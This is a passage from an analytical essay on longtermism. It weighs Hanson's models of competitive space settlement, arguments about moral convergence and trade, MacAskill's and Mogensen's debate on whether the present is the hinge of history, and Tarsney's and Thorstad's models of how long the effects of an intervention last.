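Strong coordination between independent powers could have the same effect. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved along by one each day, and policed the system themselves. The AI-enforced treaties described earlier would work similarly, but each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI systems.

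Detecting hidden cheating in software could be difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The last condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let people ignore their competitors without losing their territory. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might similarly protect whole galaxies, though it would protect neighbouring star systems much less.

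If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. If each condition has an even chance of arising when the earlier ones fail, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. For that minimum to fall below 1%, each condition would need a chance of almost 80%. These figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. Assadi concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake. That seems right, but the formula doesn't show that such a future is likely, since one lasting success at any of the three stages could prevent it.

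### Whether some goals compete better than others

Competition changes a society's goals only if some goals help their holders to win. Human goals often do. A country of pacifists will struggle to raise an army, and people who want large families tend to have more descendants. But an AI's final goal need not affect how well it fights or builds. An AI that wants to fill a galaxy with concert halls has the same reason to gather resources first as one that wants only to spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if AI systems with different final goals were equally good at gaining power, one set of values would have little tendency to outcompete another.

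In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano illustrates the idea with a world in which humans control 99% of resources and AI systems with unwanted goals control 1%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep 99% of the total. The name comes from game theory proofs in which one player copies the other's best strategy.

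But equal ability doesn't guarantee equal growth. If one group spends 1% of its resources on concert halls in every generation and another spends nothing on them, the first group will lose the race in the table above, however capable its AI systems are. To keep up, it has to postpone the concert halls until nobody can take its territory. Assadi notes that groups could compete hard at first and pursue their real values once they were safe. This is easy with some goals but not with others, such as giving everyone alive now a good life.

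Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also argues that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present will invest more, so they should come to own more over time. This favours patient people, but they can have almost any goal, such as building statues of themselves, so this kind of competition would remove some goals and leave many others.

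Goals could also affect power through threats. Someone who cares about animals can be blackmailed by a rival who threatens to mistreat them, while the rival may have no such weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people with good values could lose most of their resources this way, because they may also be less willing to make threats themselves. Engineers may also find some goals easier to give to an AI than others. If they could reliably train AI systems to make money but not to protect human rights, the world might drift towards money-making even though both goals would be equally competitive in principle.

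### What happens behind the frontier

The pressure to spread quickly is much weaker far behind Hanson's frontier, where most settled space would eventually lie. In his 1998 model, settlers who fall behind keep trying to catch up, so they leave most regions nearly empty. His later essay adds that even a few people who gave up the race could change this, because they could repopulate the surrounding stars within a fairly short time. Leaving them behind would hardly slow the frontier.

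These people could also keep the territory they had settled, because Hanson assumes that conquering a developed colony takes more resources than it is worth. Selection at the frontier affects their behaviour only weakly, so Hanson thinks it could be somewhat arbitrary. Different regions might therefore end up with very different societies.

This makes the bowl analogy less convincing, but it doesn't fully restore Premise 5. The people who stay behind would be descendants of frontier settlers, and their goals might depend on accidents that happened a thousand generations after anyone left Earth. A slower second wave of settlers with different goals could also use whatever the first wave left. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume that the first wave could.

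Hanson's results also depend on settlers making many short journeys. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that launching probes straight at distant galaxies involves few generations of copying, so competition might produce different strategies. If two or three generations were enough to reach nearly every star, a group that gained 1% per generation would barely increase its share. The first launches could still be a race, but selection would have few generations in which to change what the settlers wanted.

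Physical limits also reduce the effect of differences in growth before anyone leaves the solar system. Energy use can double only about 44 times from its present level before it reaches the Sun's full output. If one group's growth rate were 5% higher than its rivals', it would double about 2.2 more times than they did while they completed those 44 doublings, and so grow about 4.6 times larger relative to them. A group that started with 1% of the total would end with about 4%.

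### Setting the terms before anyone leaves

In Hanson's model, settlers are independent and no one enforces claims to empty stars. A dominant institution could change both conditions before the first launch, for example by sending an AI with every probe to enforce its rules. Hanson agrees that expansion would be slow if a strong government made all settlers prefer slow expansion and stop one another from changing.

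He describes a crucial period for this kind of coordination, which begins when independent groups can first settle other stars. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly or its technology is still improving quickly, anyone who breaks the rules and leaves early risks being overtaken by richer and better-equipped pursuers. As growth and invention slow, the pursuers lose this advantage. Once enough groups are moving away fast enough, nobody can restrain them.

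In two of the cases Hanson modelled, colonists do best to wait until growth at home has begun to slow, because waiting a little longer provides enough extra seeds to make up for the delay. If people planning to leave Earth reasoned this way, there might be time to agree on rules while growth was still fast. But once growth slowed, they would no longer have this reason to wait, and the government would lose its best chance of stopping them.

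### Why reflection might bring values together

Competition could change people's goals against their will, whereas reflection could lead people to adopt different goals because they found better reasons for them. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and careful thinkers can discover them, societies with very different founding values might eventually agree about ethics much as they agree about physics.

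Agreement might be possible even without such facts. People who disagree about a law often disagree about what it would do, and better evidence could settle that. Others might find that they share much the same values once they correct their mistakes. Assadi argues that such agreement would also make coordination easier, so reflection could help prevent an evolutionary future.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a more unusual possibility, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many distant civilisations that reason as we do, then our choosing to help with their goals is evidence that they will choose to help with ours, even though we can never communicate. Each civilisation might then pursue a compromise between everyone's goals, so that civilisations with different founding values would act in much the same way. This works only if the reasoning is sound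 and powerful institutions accept it.

Advanced AI should make reflection much easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years, starting from different beliefs and reasoning in different ways. Great wealth might help too, since people who have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others.

### Why reflection might leave people far apart

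MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to understand what is truly good and be motivated to pursue it. Premise 5 would also be in doubt if everyone agreed on a false view of what is good and acted on it. But many of MacAskill and Moorhouse's arguments are also reasons to doubt that people would agree on any view.

People today agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal. The agreement could break down once technology allowed people to pursue their final goals directly. A life designed to maximize pleasure might contain hardly any of the meaningful desires that someone else thinks a good life should satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people who have done little moral reflection to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

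Past moral progress is also weak evidence that moral reflection would undo early choices. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies that needed educated workers. Some movements succeeded because mistreated people could protest and strike. Chickens can't do either, and future engineers could design digital workers that never complain.

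If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people would rather ignore them. On one view, believing that something is wrong automatically gives a person some motivation to avoid it, so people might refuse to investigate questions whose answers could lead them to make large sacrifices. On the opposing view, a person can sincerely accept a moral claim without feeling motivated to act on it. On either view, discovering moral truths need not change how people use their galaxies.

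If there are no moral facts, it is even harder to explain why people would come to agree. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters still have to decide which experiences are most pleasant, what kinds of brain or computer can have them, and how to compare experiences that nobody has had yet. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points would settle all these questions the same way.

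Wealth also does not reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Future owners might also want ever more galaxies for themselves, as collectors want paintings.

These arguments make complete convergence seem unlikely to me, though partial convergence is quite plausible. The case against complete convergence is weakest if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who understands them, because people might then agree even if they started far apart. But they would still have to be willing to reflect, and an institution that feared its values would change could forbid reflection.

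### What early choices would still decide

If unrestrained competition shapes the future, the founders' ideals will matter little at the frontier, but the decision whether to restrain competition will matter a great deal. That decision may have to be made before independent settlers leave, because coordination becomes much harder afterward. Assadi cautions that if competitive pressures usually overpower deliberate choices, they may also overpower attempts to restrain them. A world government created to restrain competition could also become a tyranny with no outside rivals to weaken it.

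If reflection reliably leads people to the same moral views, it matters much less who leads at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator might eventually discover what was good and do it. Early choices would then matter mainly because they could cause extinction or prevent people from reflecting or acting on their conclusions.

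People who still disagree may be able to trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The minority could take the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade would achieve much less if two religions each wanted every galaxy for the worship of its own god. MacAskill previously thought that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value was below 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to 5–10%, partly because of arguments about convergence and trade.

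When groups trade, early choices affect how much each has to bargain with and what the rules allow. A majority could ban something that a minority values highly, and if only a few people hold power, some moral views may go unrepresented. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can substantially influence the long-run future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. MacAskill and Assadi reject Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority, because they think it assumes that nearly all futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. That assumption would be more reasonable if surviving civilisations reliably converged on what is good. If they don't, two futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in value because of who held power at the start.

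## Whether people alive now have unusual influence

Even if early choices last, the people alive now may not be best placed to make them. Someone who wants the long-run future to go well can spend money and effort on it today, or leave resources to later generations, who may know more and have better opportunities. Which does more good depends partly on whether the present is an unusually good time to act.

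### Spending now or investing for later

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. He uses "investing" to cover both putting money in a fund and using one's time to recruit more people who want to help everyone impartially.

The case for investing is that civilisation might last for billions of years, so waiting a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future one could improve, and money grows in the meantime. At 5% a year after inflation, a fund would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years (1.05^200). The rest of the world would be richer by then too, but if returns were one percentage point higher than the world's economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy would still be about seven times larger.

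If war, theft or careless trustees had a 2% chance of destroying the fund each year, it would have less than a 2% chance of surviving for 200 years. The expected sum would still be about 300 times the original, because the fund would be so large if it survived. Spending now is therefore justified only if a unit of resources does far more good today than it would later.

Influence in MacAskill's sense depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and had a chance to keep him out of politics, was highly influential even if they let the chance pass. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of finding out, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence.

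Leaving money to a better-informed successor can do more good than spending it now. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for the money, and your successor has an 80% chance. If the right use does one unit of good and the wrong use does none, passing the money on does 0.2 units more good on average, before counting any interest.

Donors have reason to spread their spending over time, since the first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more good than the hundredth. MacAskill builds on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good done at a time depends on how much people spend then, how fast returns diminish, and a scale factor that represents the time's influence. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, donors as a group should divide today's budget between times in proportion to each time's influence, whatever the interest rate.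 Even if the only other time worth funding were ten times as influential as now, they should spend an eleventh of the budget now.

### The prior against being special

MacAskill considers the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. One way to make this precise is to say that we are among the top million.

MacAskill knows of two views that might support the claim that people alive now have unusual influence. One is the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. The other, which MacAskill associates mainly with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that superintelligent AI will soon lock in somebody's values.

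He counters both views with a prior, the probability someone should give the claim before looking at any evidence for it. He uses the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. For example, your prior chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

Suppose a billion people live on Earth in each century for the next billion years. That makes 10^16 people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people around each, the total would be about 10^24. The prior chance of being among the most influential million would then be 10^6/10^24, or one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

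Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure its strength by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that barely meets the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Even if only 100 trillion people were still to come, the prior would be one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take a factor of about ten million. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be anywhere near that strong.

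MacAskill argues that someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who finds a supposedly shuffled deck in perfect order, suit by suit, should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Improbability alone doesn't justify the suspicion, because any particular order of a shuffled deck has a chance of about one in 10^68. The mistake may arise because current events are easier to picture than distant ones, or because people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

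His example of this bias is Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, who urged him to conquer the other Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unite China, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Emperors continued to rule China, with interruptions, until 1912, so Li Si exaggerated but was not entirely wrong.

### Why uncertainty about survival changes the prior

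In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that Parfit's claim was different from MacAskill's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive, since it includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live. Anyone who knew that this version was true would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century.

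Mogensen therefore considers a version in which only the expected number of people is astronomical. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew that N was n, the chance of being among the most influential million would be 1/n. Since we don't know N, we have to average 1/n over all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

Pr(being in the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

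It is tempting to work out the average population first and then divide one by it, which gives 1/E(N). The two results can be wildly different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people are still to come:

| Method | Calculation | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1/E(N) | 1/(0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10^18) | About 1 in a million trillion |
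| E(1/N) | 0.1/7,700 + 0.9/10^18 | About 1 in 77,000 |

The huge future contributes most of the average of N, while the short one contributes most of the average of 1/N. The correct prior is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure, and a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise it to one in ten. That is still strong evidence to expect from informal arguments, but much weaker than MacAskill's prior would require.

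Mogensen's correction supports Parfit's claim more than it supports Premise 5. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity dies out and each of us is compared with only 7.7 billion people. Premise 5, however, concerns a civilisation that survives and uses most reachable resources. If we assume that a trillion trillion people will live, the prior is again one in a million trillion, and any case for our special influence must rest on evidence or a different prior.

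### Ord's alternative

In comments on an early version of MacAskill's argument, Toby Ord objected to treating all times as equally likely to be decisive. He proposed a prior that gives early centuries a larger share of the probability, because extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, and if it happens early, no later century can be decisive.

Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Modern humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century would be about 1 in 2,000. Ord used a variant called a Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2n + 2), or about 1 in 4,000. He also thought it better to count lives than centuries. Roughly a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now,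 so counting lives raises the chance to about 1 in 40.

MacAskill rejects this approach because its answer depends heavily on what one chooses to count, and because it would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. Under the Jeffreys version, the chance of 2,000 centuries passing without a decisive event was only a little over 1%. He also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "most beautiful" or "funniest".

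That last objection seems weak, because a very funny person doesn't stop funnier people from being born later, whereas lock-in could stop later people from having much influence. But the two priors answer different questions. Ord's is the chance that an event this century will settle the future. MacAskill's is the chance that a particular person is among the most influential, and most people alive during such an event might be unable to affect it. He mentions a farmer in the Central African Republic, who lacks the opportunities a rich donor might have.

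### The evidence that now is unusual

MacAskill would not build our early position into the prior, but he accepts it as evidence. Humanity lives on one planet, while nearly everyone in an interstellar future would live somewhere else. The world economy is tiny compared with what it could become, so any given sum is an unusually large share of the total. People can communicate with almost anyone else immediately, and a single disaster could kill everybody. He thinks this evidence should cause a major update towards the view that people alive now have unusual influence.

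A rough calculation suggests how much living before humanity leaves Earth raises a person's chance of being among the most influential. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people all live before then, and that 100 billion people live between now and then. The chance that a random one of them is among the top million is 0.1 × 10^6/10^11, or one in a million. That is a trillion times higher than the prior of one in a million trillion, so an ordinary fact about where people live can be far stronger evidence than a clinical trial. The result depends on the guess of 10%, but even a guess of 0.1% would raise the prior ten-billionfold.

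MacAskill's main answer is that living on a single planet doesn't distinguish us from the rest of the 100 billion people who have lived so far. People may also live mostly on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the inner solar system would stay in close touch, since light crosses the whole asteroid belt in about an hour. Moving to other planets would also barely reduce the risk from a hostile superintelligence. Asteroids are a better reason to spread out, but he puts the yearly risk of a collision at only about one in a hundred million.

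He considers unusually fast growth the strongest evidence for our influence. Such growth can't last, and fast progress makes it more likely that somebody will soon invent a technology on which the whole future depends. Even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth would imply at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as our lives. But this argument would also apply to any of the next few centuries. Fast change may even reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future by ruining their long-term plans.

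This answer is persuasive only if the unusual period lasts for centuries. MacAskill pointed to signs that growth in the richest countries was slowing and to forecasts of falling population. If AI instead brought growth to its limits within a lifetime, the same evidence would point to the next few decades. Whether the present stands out from the next few centuries therefore depends largely on forecasts about AI, and a prior based on population can't replace those forecasts.

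The astronomical numbers also matter less for donors than they seem to. A donor probably cannot pass money to anyone living a million years from now, so only the years the money can reach are relevant. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that money can be passed on for at most 1,000 years and that there is one 20-year period in which donors should spend it. The prior chance that we are in that period is then 20/1,000, or 1 in 50, which moderately good evidence could overcome.

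MacAskill grants that this comparison is what matters for action, but he still thinks it unlikely that we, of everyone in the next 1,000 years, can do the most good. He also warns against assuming that money can't last longer than that, because even a small chance of controlling a large share of the world's wealth in the very distant future could be worth a great deal.

### Whether influence keeps rising

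MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. He asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to try to improve the long-run future directly or to pass their money on to us. That person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They could do nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. They also thought slavery was natural and torturing heretics was right, so their idea of a better future might horrify us.

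The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks it has the same result. Scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of creating people seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still don't know how easily civilisation could recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny probability of enormous value. If knowledge has been the main source of influence and will keep growing, future people should have more influence than we do. MacAskill doesn't conclude that everyone should save forever, because learning will eventually slow and every delay leaves less of the future to improve.

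The argument depends on moral progress as well as scientific progress. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that moral views may change like fashions without improving, and that recent societies seem better to us because they think more like us. If so, future people might know far more than we do and still spend our money on things we would oppose.

Mogensen raises the more basic difficulty that causes come before their effects, which makes it surprising that later people could have more influence than earlier ones. A scholar in 1600 who helped to found modern science affected everything that later came from it. MacAskill can call that scholar uninfluential only if he counts effects that work through later people as returns on investment rather than as results of direct spending.

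The argument therefore needs a clear line between spending and investing, but Mogensen can't find one. Using one's time to recruit impartial altruists counts as investing. But MacAskill suggests that a person in 1600 may have had good opportunities to shape lasting values through religious institutions, and he seems to count that as spending. Defining investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future wouldn't help, because nearly everything longtermists thought worth doing would then count as investing.

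Mogensen also argues that MacAskill tracks the wrong trend, because the choice today depends on whether spending now does more good than investing now. If the two had always been equally good and had risen together, the rise would give no reason to save. This shows a gap in MacAskill's argument, though such a history would be odd, because if money could do ten times as much good a century later, investing it would have been better than spending it, unless most of it was likely to be lost or misused before then.

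### Lasting influence without the greatest influence

MacAskill's position in his 2025 essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, sounds very different. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so this would narrow the typical spread of outcomes by about 18%.

He bases the estimate on what could happen during and after the arrival of AGI. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, and he expected that it might then take only years or decades to develop many of the technologies that could make control last. As evidence that rulers would use them, he cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

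A third is a very large share for one century. If civilisation lasted for the billion years that the Earth should remain habitable, and every century settled an equal part of the uncertainty, each would settle one ten-millionth. The expected reductions in uncertainty can't add up to more than the whole, so on MacAskill's estimate at most two later centuries could settle as much as this one.

His earlier scepticism can still be consistent with this, because he was assessing a different claim:

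| Claim | What would make it true | MacAskill's view |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the most influential people ever | A unit of resources does more good in our hands than in almost anyone else's | Quite unlikely |
| This century is decisive | Its events settle much of the future's value | They settle about a third of the variance |
| Our time has lasting influence | Events in our lifetimes predictably change the value of the distant future | Reasonably likely |

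Decisions made in one century could settle much of the long-run future even if an extra dollar spent then had very little influence. People might not know which policies would help, or governments might already be spending so much on the same decisions that a private donor would add almost nothing. A later generation with less left to decide could then do more good with each dollar because it knew which policies would help.

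Premise 5 requires only that choices made around the arrival of AGI have large and lasting effects, so it could be true even if later choices matter more. MacAskill's warning about suspicious conclusions still applies, since it would be remarkable for one century in ten million to settle a third of the uncertainty. Ord's prior suits this claim better than a count of people, because it concerns events that can prevent later ones. That prior is around 1 in 40, and good evidence about AI could raise the probability considerably.

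The difference between the claims also affects when to give. In Trammell's model, the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in reduces the value of waiting but does not count towards the influence of the present. A donor can therefore doubt that now is the most influential time and still have a strong reason not to wait 200 years, because much of what they hoped to affect might already be settled. At a 5% return, a donor who expected AGI in 20 years and planned to spend just before it arrived would have about 2.7 times as much money by then, compared with 17,000 times as much after 200 years. If returns to spending did not diminish, spending now would be better only if each dollar's influence was going to fall by more than about 60% over those 20 years.

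## Whether the long-run effects of a choice can be predicted

Someone who decides to act before AGI arrives still has to know what the action will do in the long run. Later events might cancel its effect, or the effect might last but nobody can tell now whether it will be good. These doubts need separate answers, because an institution stable enough to preserve a rule for a million years could preserve a bad rule as well as a good one.

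Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the accuracy of experts' political predictions falls toward chance within about five years, and that hardly anyone has correctly predicted events even centuries ahead.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reply in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that some long-run effects are easier to predict than most. They imagine a golf ball blown around a windy putting green. Nobody can say where it will roll next, but if it falls into a hole, it will stay there. Human extinction is similarly permanent, and a world run by powerful AI systems might be too, because their code can outlast any machine it runs on. People could influence the distant future just by changing the chance of ending up in a particular lasting state.

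### How later events cancel an effect

Tarsney built a model to work out how long an effect must last to do more good than helping people now. It compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation still exists 1,000 years from now, and the model counts only the research's benefits after that point.

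Two kinds of event could cancel the difference the research makes. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation even if the research succeeded. Or, if the research failed and humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take humanity's place.

If cancelling events have a constant chance r of happening each year, the chance that none happens in t years is (1 − r)^t, which is very close to e^(−rt) when r is small. The expected benefit of the research is then:

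p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, v_e is the value produced on Earth each year, and v_s is the value produced around each settled star each year. Settlers leave Earth at the end of those 1,000 years and spread at speed s, and n(st) is the number of stars they have reached t years after leaving. The integral runs until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years.

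Within the Milky Way, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so after t years its growth rate is 3/t a year. The expected benefit per year rises until 3/t drops to r, the yearly chance that the effect is lost, and falls afterwards. If r is one in 10,000, the peak comes at 30,000 years. Between years 10,000 and 30,000, the number of settled stars grows 27-fold, while the chance that the effect has survived falls about sevenfold. Between years 30,000 and 100,000, the number of settled stars grows 37-fold, but the chance of survival falls about 1,100-fold.

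### How slow the fading has to be

Tarsney chose mostly pessimistic values for everything except r. He supposed that if all of humanity worked on survival for 1,000 years, it could raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10^16 hours of work. $1 million buys 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10^-12 of the total, and multiplying that fraction by 1% gives p = 2 × 10^-14. He also assumed that Earth would keep producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually, that each settled star would add 300 million a year, and that settlers would travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

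The results depend enormously on r:

| Chance of a cancelling event per year | Benefit relative to public health, with space settlement | Benefit if humanity stays on Earth | Time by which 99% of the benefit with settlement has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 1 million years |
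| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 | 5.6 million years |

With settlement, the research does more good than public health if r is below 0.000135. Without settlement, r must be below 0.000000012, or about one in 80 million. As long as most of the benefit with settlement comes from the Milky Way while settlers are still spreading through it, the benefit is proportional to the integral of t³e^(−rt), which is 6/r⁴, so a tenfold lower r makes it 10,000 times larger.

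These thresholds are far too lenient for Premise 5, which concerns most reachable resources. An effect with an r of one in 100,000 beats public health by a factor of 33,000, yet it has only a 0.005% chance of surviving the million years that Tarsney's settlers would need to cross the Milky Way. Reaching most of the galaxies within range takes billions of years, even for much faster probes. For an effect to have an even chance of lasting ten billion years, r must be about 7 × 10^-11.

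Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out values of r as low as 10^-20. An AI-run institution with copies of its goals on many planets might, for example, produce such a low rate. But he suspects r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for preventing extinction. People can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if nobody makes them now.

### Where physical limits enter

The speed of light has the largest effect on the shape of the model because it prevents settled resources from growing faster than the cube of time. As a result, the expected benefit per year eventually falls for any constant r above zero. If resources could grow for ever at a steady percentage rate above r, the benefit would keep rising. Physical limits therefore make it harder for an early choice to matter for ever, even though they also make resources scarce enough to be worth claiming.

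Limits on computing affect the value of each star. Tarsney estimates 300 million people per star, assuming that settlers live on planets. If they instead surrounded stars with computers running simulated minds, each star might support the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives at a time, about 3 × 10^16 times as many.

The model leaves out the expansion of space and the gradual loss of usable energy, which become important only after billions of years. If the research still had noticeable effects that late, it would already have done far more good than the public health programmes. In the 2020 draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney also considers possible proton decay. With a half-life of 10^30 years, protons would decay at a rate of about 7 × 10^-31 a year. This decay would eventually outweigh cubic growth, but far too late to affect the comparison.

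### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also calculates the result of giving optimistic assumptions only a small probability. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. The research is then still at least 47 times as good as the public health programmes in expectation. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of stars surrounded by computers raises that multiple to more than 100 billion.

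But the chance that the money brings about that last outcome is only 10^-12 × 2 × 10^-14, or 2 × 10^-26. Many people doubt that a good decision can depend on such a small chance, however large the payoff. If it could, a stranger could persuade anyone to hand over their savings by promising a large enough reward. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that avoids this problem, and Tarsney leaves open whether the case for longtermism depends too heavily on such small chances.

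The problem is much less serious with less pessimistic numbers. One estimate Tarsney mentions implies that $1 million would lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. If that is right, and each optimistic assumption is more likely than not, the relevant chance could be one in 100 million or higher. Governments or AI companies that could change the chance of an outcome by a percentage point would hardly be relying on tiny probabilities. For them, the hard questions are how long the effect would last and whether it would be good.

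### Thorstad's criticisms

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that many estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. Bostrom calculated that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, so lowering extinction risk by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average below about two in a million per century. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today also have little control over the risk in later centuries.

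Thorstad also objects that preventing one disaster is worth less if another is likely to follow. His example is a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk from engineered diseases by 1%. Suppose these diseases have a 2% chance per century of causing extinction. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and the programme works in every century, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents. But if the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, and the programme works only in this century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries and each year of life saved costs $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

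The greater the danger humanity faces, the less valuable it may be to reduce that danger. *High risk, low reward* argues that this holds across a range of assumptions. It also affects Tarsney's comparison, because r = 0.000135 amounts to a risk of about 1.3% per century. If the 15–20% risk that many longtermists expect this century continued for ever, the public health programmes would clearly be the better choice.

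The usual reply is that we live in Sagan's "time of perils" and the risk will soon become very low, so surviving this century could be worth almost the whole future. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Tarsney adds that most of the dangers people now worry about were unimaginable a century ago, so new ones could replace them. A stable AI-run institution might make civilisation much safer, so Thorstad's argument depends on whether anyone can build one.

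*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a constant risk might be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. In Tarsney's model, the research is almost worthless compared with public health at Stern's figure, but about three times as good at a tenth of that figure.

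Uncertainty about the level of risk also raises the expected length of humanity's future. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Humanity can expect to last about five centuries at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower one, so the average is about 500 centuries. Using the average risk of about 10% would give only ten. Thorstad's calculation is right for anyone confident that the risk will stay high, but few people have good reason to be that confident.

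His third criticism is that many estimates assume people will fill all the space available, even though birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If birth rates levelled off at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Even if people did settle space, Thorstad thinks each colony might take 1,000 years to grow before sending settlers to the next star, about five light years away. Humanity would then spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light, and Tarsney's threshold for r would fall from 0.000135 to 0.0000145.

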